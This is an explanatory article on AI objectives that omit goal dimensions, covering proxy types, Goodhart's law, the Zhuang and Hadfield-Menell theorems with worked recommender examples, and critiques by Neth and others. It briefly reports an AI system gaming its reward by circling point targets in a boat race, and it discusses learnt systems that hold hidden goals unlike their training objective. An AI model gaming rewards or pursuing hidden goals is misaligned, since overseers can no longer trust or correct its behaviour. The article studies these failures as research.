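# Objectives that leave out goal dimensions the designer cannot represent

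## What does it mean for an objective to leave out a dimension the designer cannot represent?

An AI system usually works towards an objective, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, higher for better. Designers write this rule by hand, or they train a program to predict human judgements and use its predictions as the rule. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the rule is called a reward function. Optimisation changes the system's behaviour, or the world through that behaviour, so that the number rises. Designers nearly always care about more than they can put into an objective, and the consequences are a central topic of AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people want.

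Suppose a city wants good schools and judges them by test scores. Parents care about the scores, but they also care whether pupils can solve problems they haven't been drilled in, and how pupils treat each other. Each of these is a goal dimension, a feature of the world that affects how someone ranks outcomes. A feature is a dimension of a parent's goals if a difference in that feature alone can change which of two schools the parent prefers. True utility is the function that ranks outcomes by everything the designer or the people served care about. The objective used in its place, here the test score, is a proxy.

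True utility is an idealisation. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth allows the true utility function to be arbitrarily complicated. Its inputs can include fairness and justice, and he does not assume that anyone could write it down. Korinek and Balwit (2022) add in *Aligned with Whom?* that people weigh their values against each other in ways that shift over time, so their behaviour may not fit any utility function. Even then, an objective can leave out something important, because this requires only that some features matter and the objective lacks them.

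### Three kinds of proxy

The three school dimensions are test scores (t), creative problem-solving (c) and students' behaviour towards each other (b), and true utility in this example is t + 2c + 2b. School A has values of 11, 3 and 3, and School B has 6, 5 and 5. True utility is 23 for A and 26 for B, so B is the better school.

A city that ranks schools by t alone is using a subset proxy, which depends on only some of the dimensions of true utility. This proxy ranks A first, 11 to 6. The dimensions it leaves out, c and b, are called omitted dimensions.

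The city might instead measure all three and, with no idea of the right weights, add them up. Neth uses this unweighted sum to illustrate a proxy with the right inputs but too simple a form. Like the test score, it puts A first, by 17 to 16. But the two proxies respond differently if school A cuts back creative work until c falls from 3 to 1. A's unweighted sum drops to 15, which correctly ranks it behind B, while its test score stays at 11. A proxy that gives a dimension too little weight still falls somewhat when that dimension is damaged, but a proxy that omits the dimension doesn't fall at all, however severe the damage.

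A proxy can also track a quantity that nobody values for itself, such as applications per school place, because that quantity tends to be high where schools are good. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines this kind of proxy precisely. The definition starts from a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under that policy. Average vehicle speed meets this definition as a proxy for short commutes, because the two go together among human drivers. The definition puts no constraint on cases that the base policy never reaches, and optimisation can lead directly to them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a boat-racing video game in which the AI company OpenAI rewarded a system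 with points. The system found it could collect points by circling the targets, and it never finished the race.

Real proxies mix these kinds. A test score is arguably both a correlated stand-in for knowledge, since hardly anyone values marks for their own sake, and an omission of everything else. The literature does not always divide the cases this way. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes misweighting, "ontological" errors (using a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as speed for commute time) and errors of scope (measuring only part of the relevant domain), but has no separate class for omission. One of its errors of scope is a city that monitors speeds only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets, but local congestion could equally be called an omitted dimension. The paper classifies a simulated pandemic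 policy whose objective ignores political cost as an ontological error, although nothing in that objective stands in for the cost.

### Why dimensions go missing

Economists and lawyers have worked for decades on a closely related problem. A principal, such as an employer, wants an agent, such as a worker, to act in her interest. A complete contingent contract would align the two perfectly by fixing the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, but in practice people can hardly ever write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday for $200. The order looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. They compare the reasons contracts are incomplete with the reasons rewards are misspecified, and conclude that misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable rather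 than a result of careless engineering. Their reasons can be ordered by how much the designer knows about what is missing.

Designers could name some dimensions but leave them out because finding, wording and testing every term takes more effort than it seems to be worth. Contract theorists describe people saving effort on thinking and drafting, and the counterpart in AI is engineering effort. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) starts its formal model of an incomplete proxy from this kind of constraint, that people care about too many attributes of the world for anyone to list them all for a machine.

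Designers can name other dimensions but cannot measure them. A contract is of little use where a court cannot verify the facts, and a reward function cannot include what no known technique can compute or learn. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a service that recommends content. Advertising revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and content diversity are difficult to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers in their example include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Someone who can name an unmeasurable dimension still has ways to protect it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on teachers' pay. A fixed salary may serve a school better than a bonus for test results, because the bonus draws effort away from goals that nobody can measure.

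A designer may also be sure that her list of goal dimensions is incomplete but unable to say what it lacks. Korinek and Balwit observe that human goals are often "intuitively understood but difficult to express", and most people have recognised a bad outcome on sight that they could not have described beforehand. The closest parallel in contracts is planned renegotiation, in which the parties knowingly sign an incomplete agreement because they expect to learn more later. The AI counterpart is planned revision of the reward function. The parallel is loose, because parties to a contract are usually waiting to learn about the world, while this designer is waiting to learn about her own values.

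An unconceived dimension is one for which the designer has no concept, so she cannot list it even as an unknown. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would put this under bounded rationality, the limits on what people can think of and work out, but that category also includes forgetting something one already has a concept for. A designer who forgets that there might be a vase in the room knows what a vase is, so a colleague's reminder would be enough for her to fix the objective. A reminder would not help a designer who lacks the concept. Examples are hard to find because anyone who gives one already has the concept, so they have to come from hindsight or from watching someone else. A six-year-old listing what makes a school good may include playtime and a kind teacher, but she will not include academic freedom, even as something she is unsure about. Economists and logicians have formal theories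 of this condition, which they call unawareness to distinguish it from uncertainty.

In Korinek and Balwit's account of delegation, a principal has to identify her goals and convey them to the agent, and the agent has to turn them into action. Dimensions that are too costly to write down or impossible to measure are lost when she conveys her goals. A "something else" or an unconceived dimension is lost earlier, when she tries to identify her goals. Better sensors and cheaper engineering therefore help with the two milder grades and do little for the other two.

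It is also unclear how anyone can care about an unconceived dimension, one she has no concept of. Part of the answer is that people who live with a system may have concepts its designer lacks. The rest depends on what counts as caring. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) repeats a list by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, a co-author, of things an AI system might align with, including instructions, expressed intentions, informed preferences and well-being. Nobody can give instructions about something she cannot think of, so if true utility means the designer's instructions, it contains no dimension she has not conceived. It can contain many if it means her well-being or what she would want with better information. Unconceived dimensions should therefore be rare if true utility means instructions, and should arise mainly where designer and users differ.

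### Where the comparison with contracts breaks

Contracts between people work even though they are incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with a thought experiment from earlier work on AI safety. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. After deployment, a vase of water stands in its path. The reward does not depend on the vase, so the robot goes straight through it. A human worker on the same terms would walk around it. Her written contract does not mention vases, but it also has implied terms, and if she broke the vase she might have to pay for it, lose her job, damage her reputation or feel ashamed. Courts and shared norms fill the gaps in the contract, as both parties knew they would when they signed it.

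The robot has no such backing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to supply it, which means building systems that can predict what a community would condemn and that assign negative value to doing it. They do not want engineers to give the robot a fixed list of norms, because the list would be as incomplete as the contract. For example, nobody would mind the broken vase if the boxes held medical equipment for trauma patients.

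One half of that demand looks easier to meet now than in 2018, because a language model trained on a vast quantity of human writing has plenty of information about how people regard broken vases. Its objective may still give that information no weight. Even among people, norms can fill only some gaps. A judge can read a forgotten term into a contract because she and the community have the concept that the drafters failed to apply. Norms can't make up for a designer's ignorance in this way when everyone shares it, because no one has conceived of what is missing.

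### Extreme values and Goodhart's law

Leaving a dimension out of an objective matters more because optimising that objective may change the dimension. The classic statement of this problem is by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. His *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) considers a system that optimises a function of n variables under an objective that depends on only k of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got what he asked for rather than what he wanted.

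In the school example, an hour of drama adds nothing to the test score and an hour of drill adds a little. A head teacher who maximises only the score will therefore move hours from drama to drill until no drama is left. This happens however little the last hour of drill adds, because the hour of drama counts for zero. Russell is right to say "often", though. Drama suffers because it competes with drill for the same hours. If it happened to raise test scores, the same head teacher would protect it.

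Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A statistical link between the measure and the goal that held while nobody was acting on the measure tends to collapse when people use the measure for control. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who expressed the core idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy.

The law concerns the quality of the measure, which can decline even as the goal advances. For example, test scores may become a poorer guide to education in a city whose schools are improving. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) opens with teaching to the test and uses the term "proxy failure" for cases from economics, academia, machine learning and ecology. Neth adopts the term for the more serious case where maximising the proxy eventually lowers true utility.

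### Two different gaps

An objective can leave out human values, but the designer's picture of the system can also have missing dimensions. Economists assume that a worker already has goals of her own. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield remark that an AI system seems at first to differ, because its designer sets its goal.

For systems that learn, this is less secure than it sounds. Training favours behaviour that scores well on the training objective, but this does not necessarily give the system that objective. Kenton and colleagues describe how the learnt model may itself be an optimiser, with an objective that may differ from the training objective once the system meets situations outside its training. If the learnt objective depends on a feature the designer does not know about, the system has a goal dimension that is missing from her picture of it.

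Suppose school governors tell a new head teacher to raise test scores. Their objective has a gap because they forgot about drama. They also don't suspect that the head teacher wants to become mayor, which is a gap in their understanding of the head teacher. Fixing one gap doesn't fix the other. If the governors added drama to the instructions, the head teacher would still want to become mayor, and a head teacher who only wanted to follow the original instructions would still have cut drama.

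The two gaps only partly match the usual distinction between outer and inner alignment. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) says that outer alignment concerns a misspecified objective, and inner alignment concerns a mismatch between a well-specified objective and the behaviour that emerges. An objective with the wrong weights is an outer problem even when no dimension is missing. If a system picks up an extra goal that its designer has detected and understood, there is an inner problem but no gap in her picture of the system. That gap also varies in degree, because it depends on what she knows. She may suspect that the system is after "something else", or the system's behaviour may depend on a feature for which no human being has a concept.

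Describing a system as having goals is open to dispute. Kenton and colleagues say that no one yet knows how to define an AI system's intent mathematically. Korinek and Balwit use a weaker standard and call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. By that standard, a goal dimension of a system is a feature that an observer has to include in the description to predict what the system will do, and a designer who leaves it out will eventually predict wrongly.

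## What happens to the omitted dimensions when a proxy is optimised?

Russell warned that a system will often push unconstrained variables to extreme values, but he offered only an intuition for this claim. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a mathematical model in which they proved a version of it, along with a second theorem about how much damage can follow. The system in their model pursues exactly the proxy it receives and has no hidden goals, so any harm comes from what the proxy omits.

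### The model

A state of the world in this model is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the designer cares about ("attribute" is the paper's word for a goal dimension). For the content recommender, these are revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being. True utility, U, turns the list into a single number. U is continuous, so a tiny change in the world never makes it jump, and strictly increasing, so more of any attribute is better if the others stay the same. A harm such as pollution therefore has to go in with its sign reversed, as clean air.

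Limited resources restrict which states can occur. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C represents the resources s requires. C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so raising any attribute requires more resources. While C(s) < 0, some resources are unused, and the system can raise one attribute without lowering another. Once C(s) = 0, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute i also has a lower bound, bᵢ.

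The designer picks J of the L attributes, where J is less than L, and writes a proxy that depends only on those. The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in each of them. It may weight them badly, but everything it rewards is good, and it would be a reasonable objective if no other attributes mattered.

The world then moves from its initial state along a continuous path of feasible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that optimisation is complete, so the proxy eventually approaches its highest feasible value, or grows without bound if it has no highest value. They treat the system as a black box and assume nothing else about the path, so their results cover any algorithm that eventually maximises the proxy.

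### The recommender, worked through

In the recommender example, true utility is the sum of four attributes: revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on a screen. The proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, which leaves diversity and well-being high, so the example uses starting values of 2 each for revenue and engagement quality and 6 each for diversity and well-being. Each attribute has a lower bound of 0 to keep the arithmetic simple.

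| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Slack used up | 3.74 | 3.74 | 6 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| All four equal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back at the starting utility | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The squares add up to 80 at the start, so the system has 20 units of slack. If it uses them equally on revenue and engagement quality, true utility rises from 16 to about 19.5 without lowering any attribute. After that it has to take resources from diversity and well-being. The early trades still help because diversity and well-being are more plentiful than revenue and engagement quality, and true utility peaks at 20 when all four stand at 5. The trades continue because the proxy can still rise, and by (7, 7, 1, 1) true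 utility is back at 16. The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers true utility by almost 2.

A designer who watched only the first half of this process would conclude that the proxy worked well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the same rise, plateau and fall, and they find that every proxy made from two attributes leads to a loss. With the numbers above, true utility ends at 14.14 for any pair, below its starting value of 16. A proxy that sums three of the four attributes still drives the omitted one to 0, but true utility ends higher than it started, at about 17.3.

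### Why omitted attributes end at their lower bounds

By Theorem 1, if the path converges to a state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that state. This holds for any continuous, strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the path settles in a state where an omitted attribute, say diversity, is still above its lower bound. Lowering diversity slightly leaves the proxy unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on diversity, but it reduces C, which is strictly increasing in every attribute. Since C is continuous, the system can then increase revenue slightly without breaking the constraint. This raises the proxy, so the state where the path settled did not maximise it. But under complete optimisation, a path that settles must settle at a maximum. Diversity must therefore have been at its lower bound.

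The theorem depends almost entirely on the assumption that C rises in every attribute, which makes all attributes compete for the same resources. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, complained that the result relied heavily on such strict-increase assumptions. The complaint is fair, because the assumptions rule out cases like drama lessons that happen to raise test scores, and so remove the word "often" from Russell's claim. The theorem applies to a real omitted dimension only to the extent that it competes with the dimensions in the proxy.

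Neth notices that the proof never uses the assumption that true utility increases in every attribute; it only requires the proxy and the cost to be increasing. The theorem therefore also covers proxies that merely correlate with the goal. For example, if true utility is x and the proxy is y, maximising y drives x to its lower bound as long as both draw on the same resources. Neth takes this as one explanation of why correlations between a proxy and a goal disappear under optimisation.

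Theorem 1 does not imply that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the end state is not necessarily suboptimal. An attribute at its lower bound might matter little, or the lower bound might be quite acceptable, as with the proxy that covers three of the recommender's four attributes.

### How far true utility can fall

Theorem 2, stated below, is about the size of the loss. For a given number u, optimisation is u-costly if true utility ends at or below u on every path along which the proxy tends to its highest feasible value. On a path where the proxy keeps returning towards that value without settling, the definition requires true utility to keep dropping to about u or lower.

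*The set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact for every number u if and only if, for every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on J < L attributes and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever bₖ < B.*

A set of points in ordinary space is compact if it is closed, meaning that it contains its edge, and bounded, meaning that it fits inside a large enough box. Neth gives the example of a disk, which is compact only if it includes its rim. The whole region above a diagonal line is not compact either, because it goes on forever. The sets in Theorem 2 are automatically closed because U and C are continuous, so the condition only requires them to be bounded. For any standard of acceptability u, however low, the feasible states that meet it must not extend endlessly in any direction. If someone keeps changing the world in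 one direction, it must eventually become either infeasible or worse than u.

One of Neth's examples meets the condition. Happiness (x) and beauty (y) are the only attributes, true utility is x + y, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Neither attribute can exceed about 4.32, so for utility to reach u, neither can fall below about u − 4.32. The feasible states with utility of at least u therefore all lie within a box.

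The condition fails in another of his examples, where the constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and true utility is x + 2y. Giving up one unit of x allows one more unit of y, which contributes twice as much utility. The state (−10, 15) has a utility of 20 and (−100, 105) has a utility of 110, so the set of acceptable states is unbounded. Optimising a proxy that measures only y drives x to its lower bound, as Theorem 1 requires, and true utility rises throughout.

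The proof needs boundedness to ensure that some acceptable state has the highest proxy value. Fix a standard u and call an affordable state acceptable if it meets u, ignoring for now the lower bound on an omitted attribute k. If the set of acceptable states is compact, one of them has the highest proxy value in the set. Starting from that state, lower k slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. The result has a higher proxy value than any acceptable state, and it is feasible provided that the lower bound on k is low enough to allow the step. A path that maximises the proxy must eventually exceed the highest acceptable proxy value, and from then on every state it visits is worse than u. If the set of acceptable states were unbounded, it might have no highest proxy value, and the proxy could keep growing while true utility stayed above u. For the converse, Zhuang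 and Hadfield-Menell show how to construct such a proxy and a corresponding path whenever the set is not compact.

The example of happiness and beauty also shows that an optimiser can end up giving up a lot of beauty for very little happiness. Suppose it starts at (3, 3), where true utility is 6, and maximises happiness alone. If beauty cannot go below 0, it ends near (4.25, 0), with a true utility of 4.25. With a lower bound of −10, true utility ends at about −5.7, and with a lower bound of −100, at about −95.7. Lowering the bound from 0 to −100 raises final happiness by only 0.07. True utility can fall below −50 only if the lower bound on beauty is below about −54.3, which is the value of B for that threshold.

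The recommender example meets only some of the conditions of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it meets them all. The feasible states lie inside a ball of radius 10, so compactness holds. But the model also requires cost to rise with every attribute, and a sum of squares does this only for values of zero or more. A well-being of −3 has the same cost as a well-being of 3, so pushing it below zero leaves no extra room for revenue. Even with negative lower bounds, the proxy reaches its maximum with diversity and well-being at 0, and true utility stops falling at 14.1. The example illustrates the rise and fall in true utility, but the theorem's unlimited loss requires a cost that keeps falling as an attribute gets worse, as in Neth's example.

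The paper's description of the states as "unboundedly undesirable in the limit" also needs care. In any one world the lower bounds are fixed, and since U is increasing, true utility can never fall below its value when every attribute is at its lower bound. The theorem is about how outcomes vary across worlds: for any level of disaster, some lower bound is low enough to guarantee it. Whether the omitted dimensions of actual human values have lower bounds that low is an empirical question. Neth attacks the argument partly on this point and also objects to compactness itself.

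The theorem guarantees an eventual loss whether the proxy lists one attribute out of 1,000 or 999. A single omitted attribute is sufficient if its bound is low enough. It makes no difference whether the designer left the attribute out to save effort, could not measure it or had no concept of it. Better measurement may improve outcomes early in the optimisation, but under the theorem's conditions it does not prevent the eventual loss unless the proxy then includes every attribute.

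### When trades turn bad

Compactness is an abstract property, and it is hard to tell by looking at a real problem whether it holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore give a more intuitive condition that implies it, which uses a quantity they call sensitivity. The sensitivity of attribute i is

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ),

the rate at which true utility rises with the attribute divided by the rate at which cost does. In plainer words, it is the extra true utility from spending one more small unit of resources on that attribute. It depends on the current state, so people can care a lot about diversity when there is little of it and hardly at all when there is plenty.

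In the recommender, each attribute adds to utility at a rate of 1 and to cost at a rate of twice its value sᵢ, so its sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). When the slack runs out, revenue has a sensitivity of about 0.13 and diversity about 0.08, so moving resources from diversity to revenue raises utility. At (5, 5, 5, 5) every sensitivity is 0.1, and no transfer raises utility. At (7, 7, 1, 1) revenue's sensitivity has fallen to 0.07 and diversity's has risen to 0.5, so a small transfer from diversity to revenue loses seven times as much utility as it gains. The system still makes the transfer because the proxy gives diversity no weight.

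Proposition 1 says that compactness holds if three conditions are met together:

- each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and it tends to zero;
- U and C are additively separable, which means that each is a sum of terms and every term depends on only one attribute;
- the cost of raising any attribute always increases at a rate of at least η, where η is some fixed number above zero.

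A straight path that starts at a feasible state and stays feasible indefinitely must lower some attributes while raising others, because if none fell, the resources required would rise steadily until they exceeded the supply. The true utility gained per unit of resources spent on the rising attributes shrinks towards zero, while the utility lost per unit taken from the falling ones never shrinks. Eventually, each unit moved loses more utility than it gains by at least a fixed margin, so true utility falls without limit.

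A small example meets all three conditions. Let the budget be x + y ≤ 4 and true utility be −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ, so that each added unit of an attribute helps less than the one before, and harm grows rapidly as the attribute becomes scarce. At (2, 2), true utility is −0.5. A system that maximises only x and can lower y to −10 ends at (14, −10). The twelve extra units of x add less than 0.25 to true utility, but the loss of y brings it down to about −1,024.

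The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, explains the constraint as a fixed resource, such as money, that can raise any attribute from its minimum. On this reading, the conditions on returns and cost are quite ordinary, since most things people want show diminishing returns and few are free. Separability is much harder to accept, and the reviewer who questioned the strict-increase assumptions called it "an incredibly strong assumption". It implies that the value of one attribute never depends on the level of another, so knowing some facts could not make a pupil's creativity more valuable. But the condition in Proposition 1 is sufficient, not necessary, so a failure of separability does not show that a proxy is safe. Neth's example of happiness and beauty breaks the requirement about η, because the amount of the resource needed to restore a little beauty shrinks towards zero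 as beauty becomes very negative, but compactness still holds.

The same reviewer restated Theorem 2 as the claim that the loss is unlimited unless one can move arbitrarily far without an unlimited loss, which makes it sound almost circular. This criticism is partly fair, and the meta-review of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell described the paper's achievement as formalising "accepted lore". The formal version is still useful because it makes the assumptions explicit. Someone who knew only Russell's remark could not have known from it that the argument needs competition for resources, or that the worst outcomes need very low lower bounds.

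### What the model leaves out

The theorems describe where a path ends but not how long it takes to get there. An omitted attribute might reach its lower bound within a day or in a million years, and in the second case the designers would probably have replaced the system long before then. Neth notes that any claim about speed would need further assumptions about how the system moves through the possible states.

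The theorems also don't determine how true utility changes early on. The recommender in the table used its slack first, and true utility rose. The model also permits a system that starts by eliminating diversity and well-being while raising revenue and engagement quality only from 2 to 2.1. True utility then drops from 16 to 4.2 almost at once, and climbs to 14.1 as the system uses the freed resources. Both systems maximise the same proxy and finish in the same state. An observer who sees true utility rise or fall early on can't tell from the theorems what will happen next.

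The model also assumes that every action has a definite result. Neth sketches a repair in which each number in the list stands for an attribute's expected value, its probability-weighted average over the possible outcomes. The proofs still hold, but true utility then depends only on these averages, so it can't express a concern for how attributes combine, such as a wish that food and clean water should reach the same village. The model also assumes that the system causes every change in the world. In reality, floods, elections and rival systems affect the same attributes. Neth allows that such outside causes could keep an omitted attribute away from its lower bound, though he thinks it unwise to count on them.

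*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats both the environment and the designer's true preferences as uncertain, and includes a limit on how hard the system optimises. Under its conditions, a very capable system causes a catastrophe unless its proxy carries an impractically large amount of information about those preferences. If optimisation pressure is low enough, though, even a proxy that carries little information can do better than the best policy chosen without any. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models optimisation with a probability distribution over states instead of a path through them. The distribution concentrates on high-scoring states as the system's power grows. The paper also gives a condition under which a proxy can be catastrophic even if it depends on every attribute.

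The model has one human designer with fixed and consistent preferences. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertain preferences, the limits of human rationality and how to combine several people's preferences to future work. Another reviewer doubted that a fixed list of real numbers and a single score could capture human preferences in general. The reviewer also objected that the model assumes a system able to carry out arbitrary tasks, which no system could do in 2020. The second objection is much weaker now that general-purpose systems have spread, but the first is as strong as it was.

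The system in the model also has no information about what people want beyond the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that it "has no inherent connection to the human's utility function". It cannot ask users what they want, and it does not guess that they might miss diversity. The theorems would still apply if it had information about human preferences, unless that information changed what it pursued. If it gave even a small weight to a guess that people value diversity, its objective would depend on diversity, which would no longer be an omitted dimension.

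## When is leaving out a dimension harmless, and when is it disastrous?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that leaving out a dimension causes harm depends on compactness, meaning that the feasible states that meet any given standard do not extend endlessly in any direction. Neth accepts their proofs but argues that compactness is a poor way to tell harmful omissions from harmless ones. Optimising the proxy is harmless in some worlds that meet the condition and plainly harmful in some that violate it.

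### Compactness is too weak and too strong

Neth's example has two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can go below 0, 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, and true utility is x + y. A system that maximises happiness alone ends in the same state, with a true utility of 4.25, whether it starts at (3, 3) or (2, 2). True utility falls from 6 in the first case but rises from 4 in the second, because the second start leaves more than half of the resources unused and beauty has only two units to lose. Compactness doesn't depend on the starting state or the lower bounds, so it holds in both cases and is too weak to show that anyone ends up worse off.

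The compactness assumption is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. If true utility never falls below 0, every feasible state meets a standard of −1. The set of states meeting that standard is then unbounded, and so not compact, because making an attribute worse never requires more resources. Neth illustrates this with the sigmoid function, which maps x + y into the range between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states. The start at (3, 3) now scores 0.998 and the end state 0.986. The system makes the same choices as before and the world gets worse in the same way, but the compactness assumption no longer holds.

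This second objection works against compactness as a general account of proxy failure, but it does not refute Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. The theorem is about unlimited loss, which a utility function with a floor rules out by definition. Still, most people who worry about a bad proxy would also worry about a large finite loss. Neth adds that there are independent reasons to avoid unbounded utility functions, because they cause trouble in the theory of choice under uncertainty.

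### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions in place of compactness. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if every feasible state that maximises true utility has at least one omitted dimension above its lower bound. Theorem 1 implies that a proxy's path can settle only where all the omitted dimensions are at their lower bounds, so under Minimal Balance it never settles at a feasible state that maximises true utility. Neth defends the condition by comparing dimensions to parties who bargain over fixed resources. A reasonable bargain would not give every omitted party the minimum.

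The condition can fail even when people care about the omitted dimension. In another of Neth's examples, true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and the constraint is 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with x and y at least 0. Raising x uses a lot of resources for little benefit, so the state (0, 3.58) maximises both the proxy and true utility, and leaving out x does no harm.

Actual Balance uses the starting state as its benchmark instead of the ideal. It holds if some omitted dimension starts above its lower bound, and every feasible state with that dimension at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. Giving up a little significance per paper may be worthwhile if the department publishes many more papers, but Actual Balance holds if no number of papers could make up for losing all significance. Together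 with Theorem 1, Actual Balance implies that a proxy whose path settles leaves people worse off than they began.

Neth also defines two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the highest feasible true utility minus true utility at the proxy's maximum, and it is positive under Minimal Balance. Actual proxy loss is true utility at the start minus true utility at the proxy's maximum, and it is positive under Actual Balance. In the world of happiness and beauty, the best state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a true utility of 6.64. The table shows both losses for two starting states and two lower bounds on beauty.

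| Start | Lower bound on beauty | True utility at start | True utility at proxy's maximum | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0 | 6 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 4 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −0.25 |
| (3, 3) | −10 | 6 | −5.68 | 12.32 | 11.68 |
| (2, 2) | −10 | 4 | −5.68 | 12.32 | 9.68 |

The negative entry is a gain. It becomes a loss once the lower bound on beauty drops below about −0.26, so letting the omitted dimension get slightly worse is enough to make a harmless omission harmful.

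The designer should find and maximise true utility if doing so costs less than the ideal loss, and use the proxy otherwise. This comparison requires true utility and cost to be in common units. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, and Minimal Balance requires only the set of best states. Neth counts this in their favour, because someone who doubts that value can be measured in units can still accept them.

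Actual Balance is sufficient but not necessary for harm, as the content recommender shows. Its true utility fell from 16 to 14.1 when the proxy omitted diversity and well-being. Yet a state with no diversity and about 5.77 of everything else has a true utility of 17.3, so diversity does not satisfy Actual Balance, and by symmetry neither does well-being. Losing either one alone can still leave people better off than at the start, but losing both cannot. This case does satisfy a weaker condition, which is that every feasible state with *all* the omitted dimensions at their lower bounds is worse than the start. A designer who checked her omissions one at a time would therefore miss the problem.

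Actual Balance can fairly be criticized for nearly assuming its conclusion, since it is only one short step from there to the claim that leaving out the dimension is harmful. It is still useful because people can often judge whether it holds by asking whether they prefer today's world to one where the omitted dimension is as bad as it can be and everything else is as good as resources allow. For breathable air, they obviously do. Nobody can ask this about a dimension that no one has conceived of, so the case for Actual Balance there has to rest on Neth's general thought that the world is already somewhat well-rounded and that there is some reason for the way things are.

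### Is value fragile?

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a far stronger claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He writes that human value has more than one dimension where "if just that one thing is lost, the Future becomes null", though he allows that not every loss has this effect. His examples of futures that have lost one such dimension include one without boredom, in which people replay a single ideal experience forever; one in which people lose contact with reality and live inside machines that supply pleasant experiences; and one in which nobody is conscious. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the essay and quotes its central passage in his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*.

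These futures are bad because of how the dimensions combine, not because the dimensions compete for resources. Suppose happiness is worth something only when there is beauty too, so that true utility is the product of happiness and beauty instead of their sum. If both start at 2 and have lower bounds of 0, a system that maximises happiness raises the sum from 4 to 4.25 but cuts the product from 4 to 0, even though the resources, the proxy and the end state are the same in both cases. Whether value is fragile therefore depends partly on what people value, and they disagree about that. Some of Carlsmith's friends, for example, would accept endless repetition of an optimal experience, or life in an experience machine.

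Carlsmith reconstructs a more general argument, known as extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong utility function may agree well with true utility across familiar options, but extreme optimisation searches a much larger space, where the two no longer agree. A top score on the wrong function is then no evidence of high true utility, so the best guess for the top-scoring option's true utility is the average over that space. If the space contains every possible arrangement of matter, the average arrangement is presumably close to worthless.

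Carlsmith does not think this argument is airtight, because it needs an account of when and why the agreement breaks down. He also points out that it applies to humans as well as machines. It implies that, given enough power, two utilitarians with slightly different conceptions of pleasure would each produce a future the other considers worthless. Carlsmith thinks many humans would do much better than that. If he is right, some differences in values do not lead to worthless futures even under extreme optimisation, and it would help to know which ones.

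### Missing dimensions and small errors

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that small differences in values need not be disastrous. Human values already cover a range, since people would probably still disagree after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. A future controlled by an AI system whose values fell within that range would be no worse, in expectation, than one controlled by other people. The outcome then depends on whether an AI system's values are close enough to human values, and Grace says that nobody knows how close that is.

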